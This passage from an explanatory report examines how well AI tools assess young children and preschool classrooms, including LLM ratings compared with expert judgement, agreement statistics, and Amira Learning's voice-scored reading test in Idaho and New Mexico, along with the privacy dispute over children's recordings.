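Next she can look for *invented detail* by marking the evidence for each sentence in the draft. In the Casey story, only the age, the eight months and the varied use of voice would have support. She should cut anything else unless somebody who was there can vouch for it, in which case that person's recollection belongs in the notes.

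The *interpretation* is easier to check if the teacher writes down what she thinks the event meant before she opens the draft. One sentence is enough. If the draft's interpretation differs from hers, she can compare the two, and sometimes she may prefer the draft's. She should also ask who is missing from the story, and whether the curriculum terms describe anything specific to this child.

The *child's and family's voice* needs a separate check. Cowan and Flewit (2021) warned in *Moving from paper based to digital documentation in ECE* that documentation systems designed mainly for adults risk pushing the child's voice aside. Software that analyzes children's own accounts of their play starts from something the child said, but a draft based on a teacher's notes contains the child's words only if the teacher recorded them, so any quotation should match the notes. A toddler can't correct the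 text, but she may point at a photograph to show what interested her, and her parents may know that the sound she made in the sandpit was her word for "mine". If the draft uses Māori, someone who knows the language should read it.

The family should also know that software helped write the story. New Zealand law gives children the same right as adults to ask for corrections to their information, and a representative can ask on behalf of a very young child. But a parent who assumes that the teacher saw everything in the story has little reason to ask. Gunn and colleagues wonder how older children will feel when they learn that a program wrote what they thought was a teacher's view of them. If the center has kept the notes, it can at least show these children what their teacher saw.

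## Studies comparing AI scores with expert judgement in preschools

Scores are easier to check than learning stories, which have no single right answer. A trained person can rate the same child or classroom as the AI, and researchers can compare the results. Three recent studies from mainland China and Hong Kong made this comparison. One used a language model to infer children's abilities from what they said about their play. The other two had AI rate *teacher-child interaction*, which is how teachers talk and respond to children, so their figures don't show how well AI assesses an individual child. Their methods of comparison still apply to assessing individual children, as do the problems of judging young children from a transcript.

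### How to measure agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of judgments on which the AI and the expert gave the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose experts mark 90 of 100 children "on track" and 10 as needing attention, while the AI marks all 100 "on track". Agreement is 90%, even though the AI missed all 10 children who needed attention.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

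kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the experts rate 90% of children "on track" and the AI rates 100% "on track", so by chance they would agree on that rating for 0.9 × 1 = 90% of children and on "needs attention" for 0.1 × 0 = 0%. Chance agreement is therefore 90%, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For scales with several steps, researchers often use *weighted kappa*, which gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical.

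*Correlation* shows whether two raters put classrooms in a similar order. It is 1 when their scores rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when the scores are unrelated. An AI that scores every classroom one point below the expert has a correlation of 1, though none of its scores match. The *difference in means* is the gap between the two raters' average scores, so it detects this kind of severity, but it can be zero even if the AI has ranked the classrooms at random.

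Experts also disagree with each other, so a measure of how well an AI agrees with experts needs a comparable measure for human raters. In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) used software to estimate preschool classroom ratings from transcripts, and evaluated both the software and their human raters with the same statistics.

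### Abilities inferred from accounts of free play

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Validating the Effectiveness of a Large Language Model-based Approach*, followed 29 children aged five and six in a public kindergarten in Zhejiang Province for one semester. After an hour of free play, the children drew what they had done and described the drawing to a teacher, who transcribed the description with a speech-to-text tool and proofread the transcript. The researchers asked qwen-max, a language model from Alibaba, to identify which of eight abilities were most prominent in each of the 2,224 accounts and describe the behavior that showed them.

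After half an hour of training, eight professionals (five master's students with teaching qualifications and three researchers) checked the model's output for 328 randomly chosen accounts. For each ability listed, they judged whether the model's description matched the child's account and whether the behavior fitted the ability. Of 1,714 entries, 91.1% passed both checks. The rate was 96.2% for cooperation, 84.2% for recognizing emotions and 73.1% for empathy.

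The 91.1% covers only abilities that the model listed. The professionals thought the model should have included the ability in 128 (14.1%) of the 910 cases where it had left one out. For gross motor development, such as running and climbing, the omission rate was 26.5%. A teacher who reviewed only the listed abilities would not see these omissions, just as a reviewer who checks only flagged cases in screening does not see the cases that were missed.

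The published counts also allow a rough calculation of kappa, if every entry that failed either check counts as an ability the child had not shown. Agreement on communication was about 90%, but kappa was only about 0.13. The model listed communication in 324 of the 328 accounts, so a teacher would learn very little from seeing it listed. Agreement on gross motor development was lower, at about 81%, but kappa was about 0.62. The model listed gross motor development in fewer than half the accounts and was usually right when it did, so its answer gave a teacher useful information.

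The human benchmark was also weak. The professionals saw the model's answer before giving their own, which risks automation bias. Only one professional judged each account, so the study could not measure how often they would have agreed with each other. A stronger test would have had two people list the abilities before either saw the AI's list.

Yang and colleagues then calculated each child's score for an ability as the share of accounts in which the model found it. Communication averaged 0.21 in the building blocks area and at least 0.97 in the other three play areas. The low blocks score is hard to reconcile with a random sample in which the model found communication in 99% of accounts, unless almost none of the sampled accounts came from the blocks area. A teacher who trusted the 0.21 might steer a quiet child away from the blocks without good reason.

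### How Interaction2Eval rates a classroom

Interaction2Eval rates a classroom from a sound recording. Li, Huang and colleagues tested it in *When AI Meets Early Childhood Education* (2026). They collected about 370 hours of audio from 105 classrooms of three- and four-year-olds in 41 public preschools in China. The eight assistants who collected the recordings also rated the classrooms on two published scales, ECQRS-EC, which covers support for subjects such as literacy, mathematics and science, and SSTEW, which covers emotional wellbeing and the ways adults extend children's thinking. Both scales consist of yes/no *indicators*, such as whether adults scaffold children's conversations. The researchers used 206 indicators they considered feasible to judge from audio.

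The system works in five steps:

1. A teacher wears a small recorder during the morning and uploads the file.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, adds punctuation and labels each speaker as a teacher or a child.
3. A language model corrects likely mistakes. Many Mandarin words sound alike, so the software may write *jìnqù* (go inside) when the teacher said *jìnqū* (enter the learning centers).
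4. A language model takes each indicator in turn, looks for relevant remarks, decides whether the behavior occurred and quotes its evidence.
5. The system turns the indicators into scores and suggests improvements. Under the scales' rules, a classroom gets the highest level at which it meets every indicator, and moves halfway to the next level if it meets more than half of the indicators there.

On a five-hour test, the corrections in step 3 reduced the share of wrong characters from 9.9% to 4.3%. Teachers produced 83% of the characters in the whole collection, so this result probably reflects mostly adult speech. It provides little evidence about software that scores children as they read aloud.

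The quotations in step 4 let a reviewer quickly see why the system marked a behavior as present. If the system marks a behavior as absent, there is nothing to quote, and the reviewer has to search the transcript or listen to the morning's recording. She also needs the recording to check a quotation, because it comes from text that a language model has already corrected.

### What "up to 88%" and "18 times" measure

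Li and colleagues report "up to 88%" agreement, which is the share of yes/no indicators on which the best of four language models, DeepSeek-v3.1, matched the expert on SSTEW. Its kappa on SSTEW was 0.74. On ECQRS-EC, its agreement was 87.3% and its kappa 0.71, while the trained experts reached a kappa of about 0.82 to 0.85 with each other. Results varied by subject. On SSTEW's language and communication indicators, the model agreed with experts 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87, which is as good as the experts' agreement with each other. On learning and critical thinking, agreement was 83% and kappa 0.65.

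The published 88% agreement is for indicators. Preschools would probably pay more attention to the scores built from them, which may not be right as often. If a level had four indicators and the system matched the expert on each one independently 88% of the time, it would match on all four in only about 60% of classrooms. The actual figure for scores could differ because real errors aren't independent and some wouldn't change the score.

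The 18-fold efficiency figure comes from comparing 380 minutes of expert time with 21 minutes of software time. An expert spends about 240 minutes observing, 20 coding the indicators and 120 writing a report. The software takes 5 minutes to process the audio, 12 to transcribe and correct it, and 4 to rate it and write the report. The 21 minutes include no human review. If an expert listened to the whole three-hour recording, the total would rise to about 200 minutes and the gain would be less than twofold. Half an hour of checking quotations would still leave a large gain, about sevenfold. On their project page, Li and colleagues describe the saving as a drop from 633 expert-hours to 35 for every 100 classrooms, but those 35 hours are software running time.

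They also tried the system for four weeks in 43 classrooms in Shenzhen, where it processed 127 recordings, all but four of them without manual help. They call this a 96.8% "success rate", but it doesn't measure accuracy, and they report no comparison with expert ratings for the trial. Teachers liked getting results the same day and seeing the exact quotations behind them.

### GPT-5 and the ten dimensions of CLASS

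Observers using CLASS rate ten dimensions of classroom interaction from 1 to 7. The dimensions are grouped into three domains: Emotional Support, Classroom Organization and Instructional Support. Observers usually rate between four and seven periods per classroom and average the scores.

*I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with trained raters on recordings from 38 classrooms of three- and four-year-olds in Hong Kong. The eight raters trained for two days and practiced on shared videos until their ratings were close enough. GPT-5 was given the CLASS manual and 16 practice transcripts with the raters' scores and notes. It then scored 71 transcripts, each covering 15 to 20 minutes, and the researchers compared its scores with the average of the human scores.

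| Dimension | Correlation | Raters' mean | GPT-5's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Climate | 0.44 | 5.44 | 4.28 |
| Negative Climate (reversed) | 0.09 | 6.96 | 5.87 |
| Teacher Sensitivity | 0.31 | 5.18 | 4.89 |
| Regard for Student Perspectives | 0.30 | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Behavior Management | 0.16 | 5.31 | 5.45 |
| Productivity | 0.03 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Instructional Learning Formats | 0.14 | 4.71 | 4.65 |
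| Concept Development | 0.13 | 2.43 | 2.83 |
| Quality of Feedback | 0.27 | 3.32 | 3.51 |
| Language Modeling | 0.14 | 3.07 | 3.32 |

Productivity, which is how well a teacher uses the available time, shows why one statistic is not enough. GPT-5's average score was almost identical to the raters', but the correlation between their scores was close to zero, so GPT-5 was about right overall but no help in telling one classroom from another. For Positive Climate, which covers warmth and enjoyment, its scores were more than a point too low on average but ranked the classrooms somewhat as the raters did. For Negative Climate, the raters gave 63 of the 71 observations the best possible score, so there were hardly any differences for a correlation to detect.

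Fong and colleagues also report an overall weighted kappa of 0.68, which they call moderate and acceptable under the CLASS protocol. This is surprisingly high given such low correlations. It is probably high because it combines all ten dimensions, and both GPT-5 and the raters gave most classrooms high scores for climate and low ones for Concept Development. Software that gave every classroom the same ten typical scores might also reach a respectable kappa, even though it would not distinguish any classroom from another.

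Some of the disagreement may come from the short observations, since one 20-minute period is a noisy sample of a classroom. The test was easier than ordinary use in some ways, because people rather than software transcribed the videos and the researchers left out about 83% of those available, mainly to get clear speech and a single teacher. GPT-5 did the scoring in August 2025, so newer models may do better, especially if they can use the video.

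### What transcripts leave out

The Hong Kong raters watched the videos, while GPT-5 scored only the transcripts, so their scores were based on different evidence. If a teacher kneels beside a crying boy, puts a hand on his back and gives him his cup, the transcript might contain only "Here you are." A rater would see a warm and sensitive response, but GPT-5 would have only those three words to score. Fong and colleagues suggest that missing facial expressions and tone help explain GPT-5's lower scores for Emotional Support, although they add that the raters may have been too generous.

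Managing a classroom also depends on movement and timing. A teacher may prevent a quarrel by walking over early, and the better she does this, the less there is to transcribe. Quiet children are also easy to miss, because a transcript can't show whether a silent girl is absorbed in a puzzle or has been waiting ten minutes for help.

Li and colleagues partly address the problem of missing evidence by restricting their system to behavior that people can judge from speech. In the free-play study, the evidence leaves out whatever a child doesn't mention. A boy who climbed for an hour but talked only about a beetle might get no credit for climbing, and the professionals who checked his account would have no reason to object because they read the same words as the AI.

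A reviewer who receives only the transcript, and not the video, will have the same blind spots as the AI.

### Agreement is not validity

An assessment is *valid* for a purpose if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. Close agreement with experts shows that an AI can reproduce their ratings, but if those ratings don't measure what matters, the AI's scores won't either.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons for US fourth and fifth graders. They compared these ratings with expert ratings, including some on CLASS, and with *value-added* estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results predicted. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were not correspondingly closer to the value-added estimates, and in many cases they were further away.

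The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, the ratings' link with learning often got worse. A second AI's agreement is therefore not a substitute for human review, because both models may make the same mistake. Asking one model the same question repeatedly isn't a safe check either. *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) collected ten ratings from each of eight models for every teaching element in 12 primary school videos, and the models with more consistent scores were not necessarily closer to the experts.

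Value-added estimates are imprecise, and these pupils were older than the children considered here. For a preschooler, the outcomes that matter might include friendships or confidence, which are harder to measure. Still, a district should consider more than a vendor's agreement figure before buying.

### What the researchers recommend

Yang and colleagues are the most confident, calling their approach reliable and practical for following children's development and adapting play areas. The professionals who checked the output were more cautious, saying that teachers or researchers would still need to verify it, which takes time. Li and colleagues recommend replacing yearly expert visits with monthly AI monitoring, "targeted human oversight" and occasional expert visits for what audio can't capture. Fong and colleagues want teachers to use AI ratings as evidence to reflect on, and advise against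 using them for high-stakes evaluation.

The advice about reflection fits the evidence best, because a teacher can learn from a quoted exchange even if the score beside it is wrong. Fong and colleagues also suggest using AI as a preliminary screen to direct observers where they are most needed, which is harder to defend. A screen has to put classrooms in roughly the right order, and the correlations were only 0.12 for Classroom Organization and 0.20 for Instructional Support. A district that sent observers only to classrooms with low AI scores would choose little better than at random on those two domains. It would also need to visit a random sample of the other classrooms to find out what it had missed.

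### Who reviews when the teacher is being rated

The teacher is usually the best person to review an AI's account of a child. But when the AI rates her teaching, she has a conflict of interest because she may benefit from a higher score. This can bias her review even if she is honest. Suppose the AI gets ten indicators wrong, five in her favor and five against her. She will probably notice the five against her and may not think to question the others. If she corrects only the ones she notices, half the errors remain, and all of them make her teaching look better than it was.

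She can still tell the reviewer useful things, for example that the software attributed her assistant's words to her, or that she cut a conversation short because a child was about to be sick. She should therefore see the rating and its evidence, and be able to comment and ask for a correction, but somebody else should decide whether to change the score.

California limits who can conduct ordinary CLASS observations in its state preschool program (CSPP). According to the California Department of Education's *CLASS Frequently Asked Questions for CSPP*, staff who teach at a site daily can't observe any classroom there, including their own. A certified site supervisor may observe at her own site if she does not count toward the required number of adults per child. Teaching staff must receive the results within 30 days. These rules concern human observers, but a district could apply them to anyone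 who approves or changes an AI rating.

A supervisor can have a conflict of interest too, particularly if the scores affect her center's funding or reputation. The California Department of Education currently sets no minimum CLASS score but is reviewing the data to decide on future thresholds. Once a low score has consequences, a reviewer from another organization would be safer. The conflict can also arise when the AI assesses children, since their progress may count in the teacher's evaluation.

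An independent reviewer can still be inaccurate. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites research in which 1,324 trained evaluators rated classroom videos accurately overall, but some were much more accurate than others. California requires its CLASS observers to pass a test every year, and it would make sense to ask the same of people who review an AI's ratings.

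## A spoken reading test scored by software in Idaho and Oklahoma

Idaho tests the reading of children from kindergarten to third grade every fall and spring with the Idaho Reading Indicator. In October 2025 it replaced the multiple-choice version with one in which children speak their answers and software from Amira Learning, a US company, scores them. Unlike the AI ratings in Hong Kong, which were of whole classrooms, these scores are for individual children. According to the Idaho Department of Education's *Idaho Reading Indicator*, the scores help educators identify children who may be at risk for dyslexia or need extra support.

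### From a child's voice to a risk category

The child sits at a laptop or tablet, where an animated figure explains each task and gives an example. The microphone records her answer, and a speech model scores it as right or wrong. If she is reading a passage, the software marks each word right or wrong and counts how many she reads correctly per minute. Amira Learning claims in its *Amira ISIP Assess and Amira Evaluar User Manual* for the 2026–27 school year that the model can distinguish reading errors from differences due to accent, dialect or a child's stage of speech development.

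The software then turns the marks into scores. It weights items by difficulty, produces subscores for skills such as decoding and vocabulary, and calculates an overall score that compares the child with others nationally. It also calculates a dyslexia risk score. A child who scores 30 or more is labeled "At Risk", though the company says this is not a diagnosis. The teacher sees the results within minutes, usually without anyone having checked them.

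States can add their own rules. Under the Nebraska Department of Education's *Amira Threshold Levels 2025-2026* (2025), a child in kindergarten or first grade counts as at risk if either of two scores crosses its threshold. In second and third grade, any one of three scores is enough. Such a rule misses fewer children who need help, but an error in a single score can flag a child.

In the default version, kindergartners name items as fast as they can, name letters and their sounds, blend sounds into words and take words apart, and repeat made-up words. They also answer questions about a story they hear, read single words, spell, and find target pictures in a grid. The test takes about 14 to 17 minutes. Reading a passage aloud becomes a standard task only in first grade, but a state or district can add it earlier.

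The test adapts as the child takes it. The software may end a task after several wrong answers in a row. After about a minute, it may also replace a passage that seems too hard with one from the grade below. If a first grader reads correctly but so quietly that the software marks most of her words wrong, she may be given the kindergarten passage and never get to show that she could read the first-grade one.

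The software flags tests it can't score reliably, and Amira Learning's staff check them within three business days. It prompts the teacher to listen to some other recordings. No one checks the remaining scores unless a teacher chooses to. Scores can be overridden on request, but a wrong score that looks normal can easily pass unnoticed.

### Idaho's first statewide results

In fall 2025, 57% of the children tested read at grade level, according to KOZE's *Fall Results from New Idaho Reading Indicator Provide Insightful Analysis*. The share was 44% in kindergarten and 66% in third grade. The overall result was 2.4% lower than a year earlier, according to Idaho Ed News' *About half of young students read at or above grade level*, but the change of format makes the two years hard to compare.

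Epperly asked districts with unusual results whether they had run into problems (*Schools continue to work out kinks in new statewide reading test*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of children at or above grade level.

| | Kindergarten | First grade | Second grade | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary County | 11.2 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Gooding | 26.6 | 25.3 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| Compass Charter | 62.6 | 75.8 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
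| West Ada | 66.5 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 80.3 |
| Idaho | 44 | 56 | 61 | 66 |

Boundary County had the lowest kindergarten result in the state. Andrea Fuentes, who directs curriculum and assessment there, blamed it partly on protective iPad cases that kept the software from capturing children's voices accurately. Scores improved after the district switched to touchscreen Chromebooks. She thought the equipment had probably affected only kindergarten scores.

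At Gooding Elementary, principal Brandee Sabala also had trouble with iPads. The new test runs in a browser instead of an app, and children accidentally left the page or rotated the screen. The largest problem was getting younger children to speak loudly and clearly enough. Sabala had heard in the state's training that the software detected voices about as well as an Amazon Alexa speaker, and that teachers could therefore test a whole class at once if the children spread out. The school ended up testing four to six children at a time at the back of the room while the others did quiet activities.

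Compass Charter scored well in every grade. It had practiced with the little-used speaking part of the old test and bought every student a headset with a microphone. Administrator Susan Luke said the headsets made a big difference to accuracy. She also credited the school's reading curriculum, but still thought the scores were less accurate than they could be.

West Ada, Idaho's largest district, tests whole classes at once. It held a practice test in September and spent $173,986 on 8,845 headsets. Some children muted and unmuted their microphones during the test, so the district spent another $6,500 on covers for the mute buttons.

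Kacy Proctor, who coordinates the test for the state, told Epperly that the results were mostly very similar to those of other years. Her department was confident that the results were accurate for most students. She gave several reasons for the drop in kindergarten results, including that many five-year-olds are shy about speaking and that they could no longer guess from a list of answers.

The state did change its advice, however. Amira Learning's *Meet Amira ISIP FAQ's*, written for Idaho schools, had said that headphones weren't needed and that a whole class could be tested together if the children sat apart. Idaho Ed News reported that by August 2026 the state was recommending headsets with a microphone on an arm and groups of five or six. The state offers no money for headsets, but Proctor pointed out that a class tested in groups of five needs only five. Five headsets cost about $100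 at West Ada's price.

### Equipment or reading ability

None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison, so they can't show how much of a low score came from the equipment and how much from the children's reading. Boundary County's children had probably also had more teaching and practice with the test by the time they used the Chromebooks. The district could have isolated the effect of the iPad cases by testing each child on both devices in the same week, with half starting on the iPad.

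On the old test, 49.7% of the county's children across all four grades were at grade level in the fall, according to Idaho Ed News (2024). The new figures average about 41% if the grades are equal in size, and would have averaged about 49% if the kindergartners had matched the state's 44%. This fits Fuentes's view that the trouble was mainly in kindergarten. But the test and most of the children were different, and the figures don't show that the cases were to blame.

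The state's argument from earlier years' results is also weak. In August 2026, department spokesperson Andrea Dearden told Idaho Ed News that comparing the new test with the old one was "not an apples to apples comparison". If so, similar results can't show that the new scores are accurate. Averages also hide individual errors, because children who wrongly pass offset those who wrongly fail.

On the other hand, the lower scores could be more accurate. A child who knows nothing has a one in four chance of guessing the right answer to a four-option question, but she is unlikely to guess the sound of a letter. Some of the drop in kindergarten scores may therefore reflect weaknesses that the old test missed.

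By spring, the share of kindergartners at grade level had risen from 43.9% to 72.5%. Proctor credited teachers who made sure children understood the system and learned to read. Understanding the system and reading better would both raise scores, as would better microphones and smaller groups. The statewide figures do not separate these causes.

The Idaho Department of Education's *Identified Dyslexia Assessments* (2025) recommends further diagnostic tests for children with low subtest scores. These tests give a teacher a second source of evidence about a child whom the software may have misheard, but a child whose score is wrongly high would not normally take them.

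### Rescoring a child with a speech difficulty

Better microphones do little for a child whose speech is unusual but clearly recorded. A six-year-old may read "rabbit" correctly but say "wabbit" because she can't yet pronounce the *r*. Oklahoma's education department hosts guidance for such cases, *Rescoring Passages in Amira for Students with Articulation Challenges*, but Amira Learning wrote it, so it is not an independent assessment by the state. The company says wrong marks often come from technical or audio problems but can also occur because a child has difficulty with articulation.

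EPS Learning sells a version of Amira's software called Reading Assistant. Its *How to Listen to a Student Recording* describes how a teacher can correct the software's scoring. The teacher opens the child's progress report, chooses a passage, and plays the recording while following the transcript. Clicking a word switches it between green for correct and red for incorrect, and the teacher then saves the changes.

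A teacher who knows the child will recognize "wabbit" as "rabbit", while a stranger might take it for a reading mistake. But if the word is "ring" and the child says "wing", even her teacher can't tell from the recording whether she misread the word or mispronounced it. To find out, the teacher could show her both words and ask which one means something worn on a finger.

Amira Learning also pools teachers' corrections and periodically uses them to retrain its scoring models. The company says this can improve accuracy for individual students over time, but the software does not adapt to a child's speech as she reads. If a teacher corrects the score for "wabbit" in October, the software may mark the word wrong again in May, and the teacher will have to correct it again.

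Retraining the model helps only if teachers' corrections are right. Teachers may be more likely to investigate a score that looks too low than one that looks too high. If most corrections change red words to green, the retrained model could become too lenient. The company does not say in its guidance whether anyone checks the corrections before it uses them.

Rescoring also requires a recording, and Amira Learning allows districts to turn off audio storage entirely. A district may have good privacy reasons for doing that, but its teachers would then have no recording to rescore. Children's recordings are also an issue in New Mexico's dispute over a required AI reading test.

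### Which scores a teacher can correct

According to the company's manual, educators can override the machine's scoring, but the oral reading passage is the only test task the manual shows with a transcript and recording for the teacher to review. EPS Learning's *Reading Assistant Reporting Overview* also refers to a recording of the oral fluency portion, which educators with permission can rescore.

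The manual gives no steps for correcting a letter sound, a blended word or a repeated made-up word. Kindergartners do these tasks, and their default test has no passage. A kindergarten teacher may therefore be unable to rescore any of the test, although her pupils are probably the hardest for the software to understand. She can reassign the whole test or a single subtest, but a subtest result doesn't replace the child's main score.

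Amira Learning's manual has inconsistent rules on retesting. The section on accommodations allows teachers to retest a child at their discretion after an alarm or a classroom distraction, but the section on test security lists disruptions and illness among the reasons that do not justify a retest. A district should decide which rule applies before testing begins.

It is also unclear whether rescoring a passage changes the child's risk category. EPS Learning's *What do I do if a student's scores seem off?* tells teachers that reports will reflect the updated scoring once they save it. It includes children missing from the dyslexia risk report among the problems that might lead a teacher to rescore, which suggests that the category could change, but it doesn't say so directly. The manual says that risk classifications stay the same unless "new assessment data" significantly changes the child's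 profile, but doesn't specify whether a teacher's correction counts as new data.

A district could settle this by rescoring a practice account whose risk score is near the threshold and comparing the risk report before and after. Until then, a teacher who corrects a passage should also check the risk category, because the "At Risk" label might still reflect the original error even when the word score is right.

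Teachers can't fix every error by rescoring. If the software misheard a child and moved her to an easier passage as a result, her teacher can correct the scoring of what she read, but that won't show how she would have read the harder passage. EPS Learning recommends reassigning the test when this may have happened, or when pauses longer than 15 seconds have lowered the child's reading speed.

### Pausing the test when the sound is poor

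In March 2026 Amira Learning introduced an audio check that runs while the child is still at the computer. According to the company's *Assess Subtest Audio Update* (2026), also on Oklahoma's website, the software monitors the sound during each subtest. If the quality falls below an acceptable level, the test pauses at the end of the subtest and the child receives a message to get her teacher.

A window then shows the teacher the likely cause, such as distorted speech, static or a weak microphone signal. She can listen to the child's recording, test the microphone and follow instructions for fixing the problem. When she clicks "It's Fixed", the child goes back to the start of that subtest, so the poor recording doesn't count. If the problem recurs in the same session, the teacher can continue or end the test, with a warning that the audio may affect the scores. HMH's *Assess Sub-Test Audio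 Monitoring* (2026), a release note from an education publisher, announced the same feature in April.

If the check works as the company describes, it is a better remedy than rescoring for a problem like Boundary County's. A teacher can take the case off an iPad in a minute, but she may not be able to tell what a child said from a muffled recording a week later. The check also covers kindergarten tasks that teachers apparently can't rescore, and it could help when the sound fails mid-session, as it did in West Ada when children muted their microphones.

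A school needs both the check and rescoring, because the check measures only the quality of the sound. If a child says "wabbit", her recording may be perfectly clear and the software may still mishear the word. A teacher can listen to the recording and correct the score without making the child take the test again.

The check also takes some time and attention. A teacher with six children at the back of the room has to leave the others to deal with the interruption, and a five-year-old may be less willing the second time. The company's announcement does not give the quality threshold, how often tests pause, or how many poor recordings the software misses. A teacher who continues despite a second warning should note it in the child's record so that whoever reads the score in March knows.

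### How accurate the software is with young children

The published accuracy figures for this test come from its maker, Amira Learning. The company claims 96% agreement with human experts, which it says equals the agreement between two trained teachers scoring the same reading, and accuracy above 95% for every demographic group. In its answers to Idaho schools, it also says that its software's reading speed scores correlate at 98–99% with those of human scorers. The company says that state panels have reviewed and approved this research, but approval does not mean that the panels repeated the measurements.

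The software could have missed many errors and still reached 96% agreement. Suppose a child reads 100 words and an expert marks eight of them wrong. If the software catches only four of the eight and agrees on everything else, agreement is 96%, but kappa is only about 0.65. The correlation for reading speed would not show whether scores were consistently too low.

Neither document gives separate accuracy figures for five-year-olds, particular dialects or children with speech difficulties. Results for older readers may not apply to kindergartners, who have higher voices, are still learning to pronounce some sounds, and often have to say a single sound without a sentence to give the software context.

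An average for a broad group can also hide lower accuracy for a smaller group within it. If the software were 96% accurate for 90 Spanish-speaking English learners and 86% accurate for 10 Arabic-speaking ones, its accuracy for all 100 would still be 95%. Leila, the Arabic-speaking kindergartner, would be in the smaller group. The company offers a Spanish test for Spanish speakers whom the English test flags as high risk for dyslexia, but it doesn't offer one in Arabic.

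Idaho has relied on Amira Learning's statement that its software understands many dialects. Proctor cited it when telling Idaho Ed News that children in speech therapy and English learners were not at a disadvantage. Idaho can exempt English learners in their first two years in US schools if they score below 2.0 on an English screener. Exempt children may still take the test, but the statewide results leave out their scores, and they are among the children for whom the software's accuracy is most in doubt.

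Schools can use other versions for children whom the software can't understand. In the paper version, a teacher sits with the child and marks each answer. Children who can't or shouldn't answer aloud can use a keyboard version, but Amira Learning says it is not strictly equivalent to the spoken test because it can't measure key components of reading.

To measure accuracy independently, a state could have two trained people score a random sample of recordings without seeing the software's marks. It should report correct answers marked wrong separately from wrong answers marked correct. The sample would need to be large enough to report results by age, dialect, home language and speech difficulty. It should include letter sounds and blended words, not only passages, because most kindergartners don't read a passage on the test.

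## New Mexico's dispute over a required AI reading test

New Mexico chose the same company's reading test as Idaho, and the dispute there has been more about what happens to a child's recording after the test than about microphones. A teacher needs that recording to correct a score, so a district that deletes it to protect the child also loses a way to check the result.

### From required to optional

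Amira Learning merged in June 2024 with Istation, whose reading test New Mexico schools were already using. Starting in the 2025–26 school year, the state's Public Education Department required the combined test for all public school children from kindergarten to second grade. They take it three times a year, or monthly if they are not yet proficient. In *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for the Legislature's education study committee, Ortiz (2026) found it unclear how the department had vetted the software or whom it had consulted.

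On 30 July 2026, Santa Fe's superintendent, Christine Griffin, announced that the district would stop using the test until the state gave guidance on privacy. Robbins (2026) reported in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that if no guidance came by 14 August, the district planned to use i-Ready, a computer program that doesn't record children's voices. A few days later, Los Alamos also paused the test over concerns about security and accuracy. Superintendent Jennifer Guy wrote to the state, "Our families are asking questions we cannot fully answer." Los Alamos turned to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives and scores.

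The department relented on 4 August with a memo that allowed districts to use a paper version or apply for a waiver to use a different test, according to the local news site nm.news. Later that month, Las Cruces had written confirmation that its old recordings had been deleted, and its board was also questioning the test's reliability (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future*). Albuquerque, the largest district, kept the test but promised to scale back voice recording and delete more data, according to KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026).

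In late August, 35 legislators from both parties asked the department to inform parents better and to require parental consent. By 1 September, 18 of the state's 189 districts and charter schools had chosen other tests, according to Romero (2026) in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*. The department was also inviting proposals for future reading and mathematics tests, so the whole state could eventually switch tests.

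### What parents feared and what the company promised

Parents in Santa Fe told the district they were worried that the company was keeping recordings of children's voices to train products it sells. Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to enter second grade in Albuquerque, told Robbins that the company had collected her child's biometric data for a year without her knowledge or consent.

The company's public assurance addresses only part of that worry. In a February press release, Amira Learning (2026) said that it never uses student data to train "public or third-party AI models". The promise doesn't cover Amira's own models, and the company's guidance on rescoring says that it retrains its scoring models with teachers' corrections. The promise may reassure parents who object only to strangers getting the recordings, but it won't reassure those who object to any commercial training.

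There were also two accounts of how long the company keeps the recordings. Its privacy policy lets districts decide, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Santa Fe schools pause state required Amira reading software over privacy concerns*. Ortiz found that the company kept de-identified audio for the length of the state contract and that districts could ask for its erasure. Both could be true if most districts never gave an instruction. But a teacher can play back a particular pupil's reading, so presumably something still links the "de-identified" file to the child.

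The department now lets districts delete recordings daily, weekly or at the end of the year, or not save them at all. Its spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, told Romero that the test is not a chatbot or a large language model and makes no instructional decisions. That is a fair answer to concerns about young children using chatbots, but it does not address the parents' complaint, which would apply to any software that stored a child's voice.

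The distinction could matter in any student data rule the state adopts. Ortiz cites a California bill that would bar companies from using student data to train *generative* AI systems. If New Mexico copied that wording, the rule might not cover Amira, since the test is not generative by the department's account. To protect student recordings, a rule would have to cover any model trained on them, generative or not.

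If schools can't give a reading test without a parent's consent form, some children will go untested because the form was never returned. DeRadke wants her child assessed, but not by an AI tool. Her position suggests a better arrangement, in which a school could ask for consent to the recording and give the paper test to any child whose parents refuse or don't reply.

### Accuracy, and a model that changes

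Ortiz's brief lists the same 96% agreement with human raters that the company advertises. Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body* reports that some teachers had seen scores that didn't match what a child could do, especially when the child had a foreign accent or a speech disorder. The teachers' reports come without counts, so they can't show how common the problem is. But a high average agreement rate could hide mistakes in scoring these children.

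Albuquerque's leaders point to results from the end of May 2026, when 34% of the district's first graders and 39% of its second graders were proficient, the highest figures since at least 2021. However, the district was using Amira both to tutor children and to test them, and the test had changed that year. Better reading, the change of test, and practice with the software could each explain part of the rise.

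The legislators also wrote that a model's behavior can change once a company trains it on children's voices. Their worry was that the same reading might get a different score in May than it would have in September. They called this *model drift*, though engineers often use the term for a model that stays the same while the people or conditions around it change.

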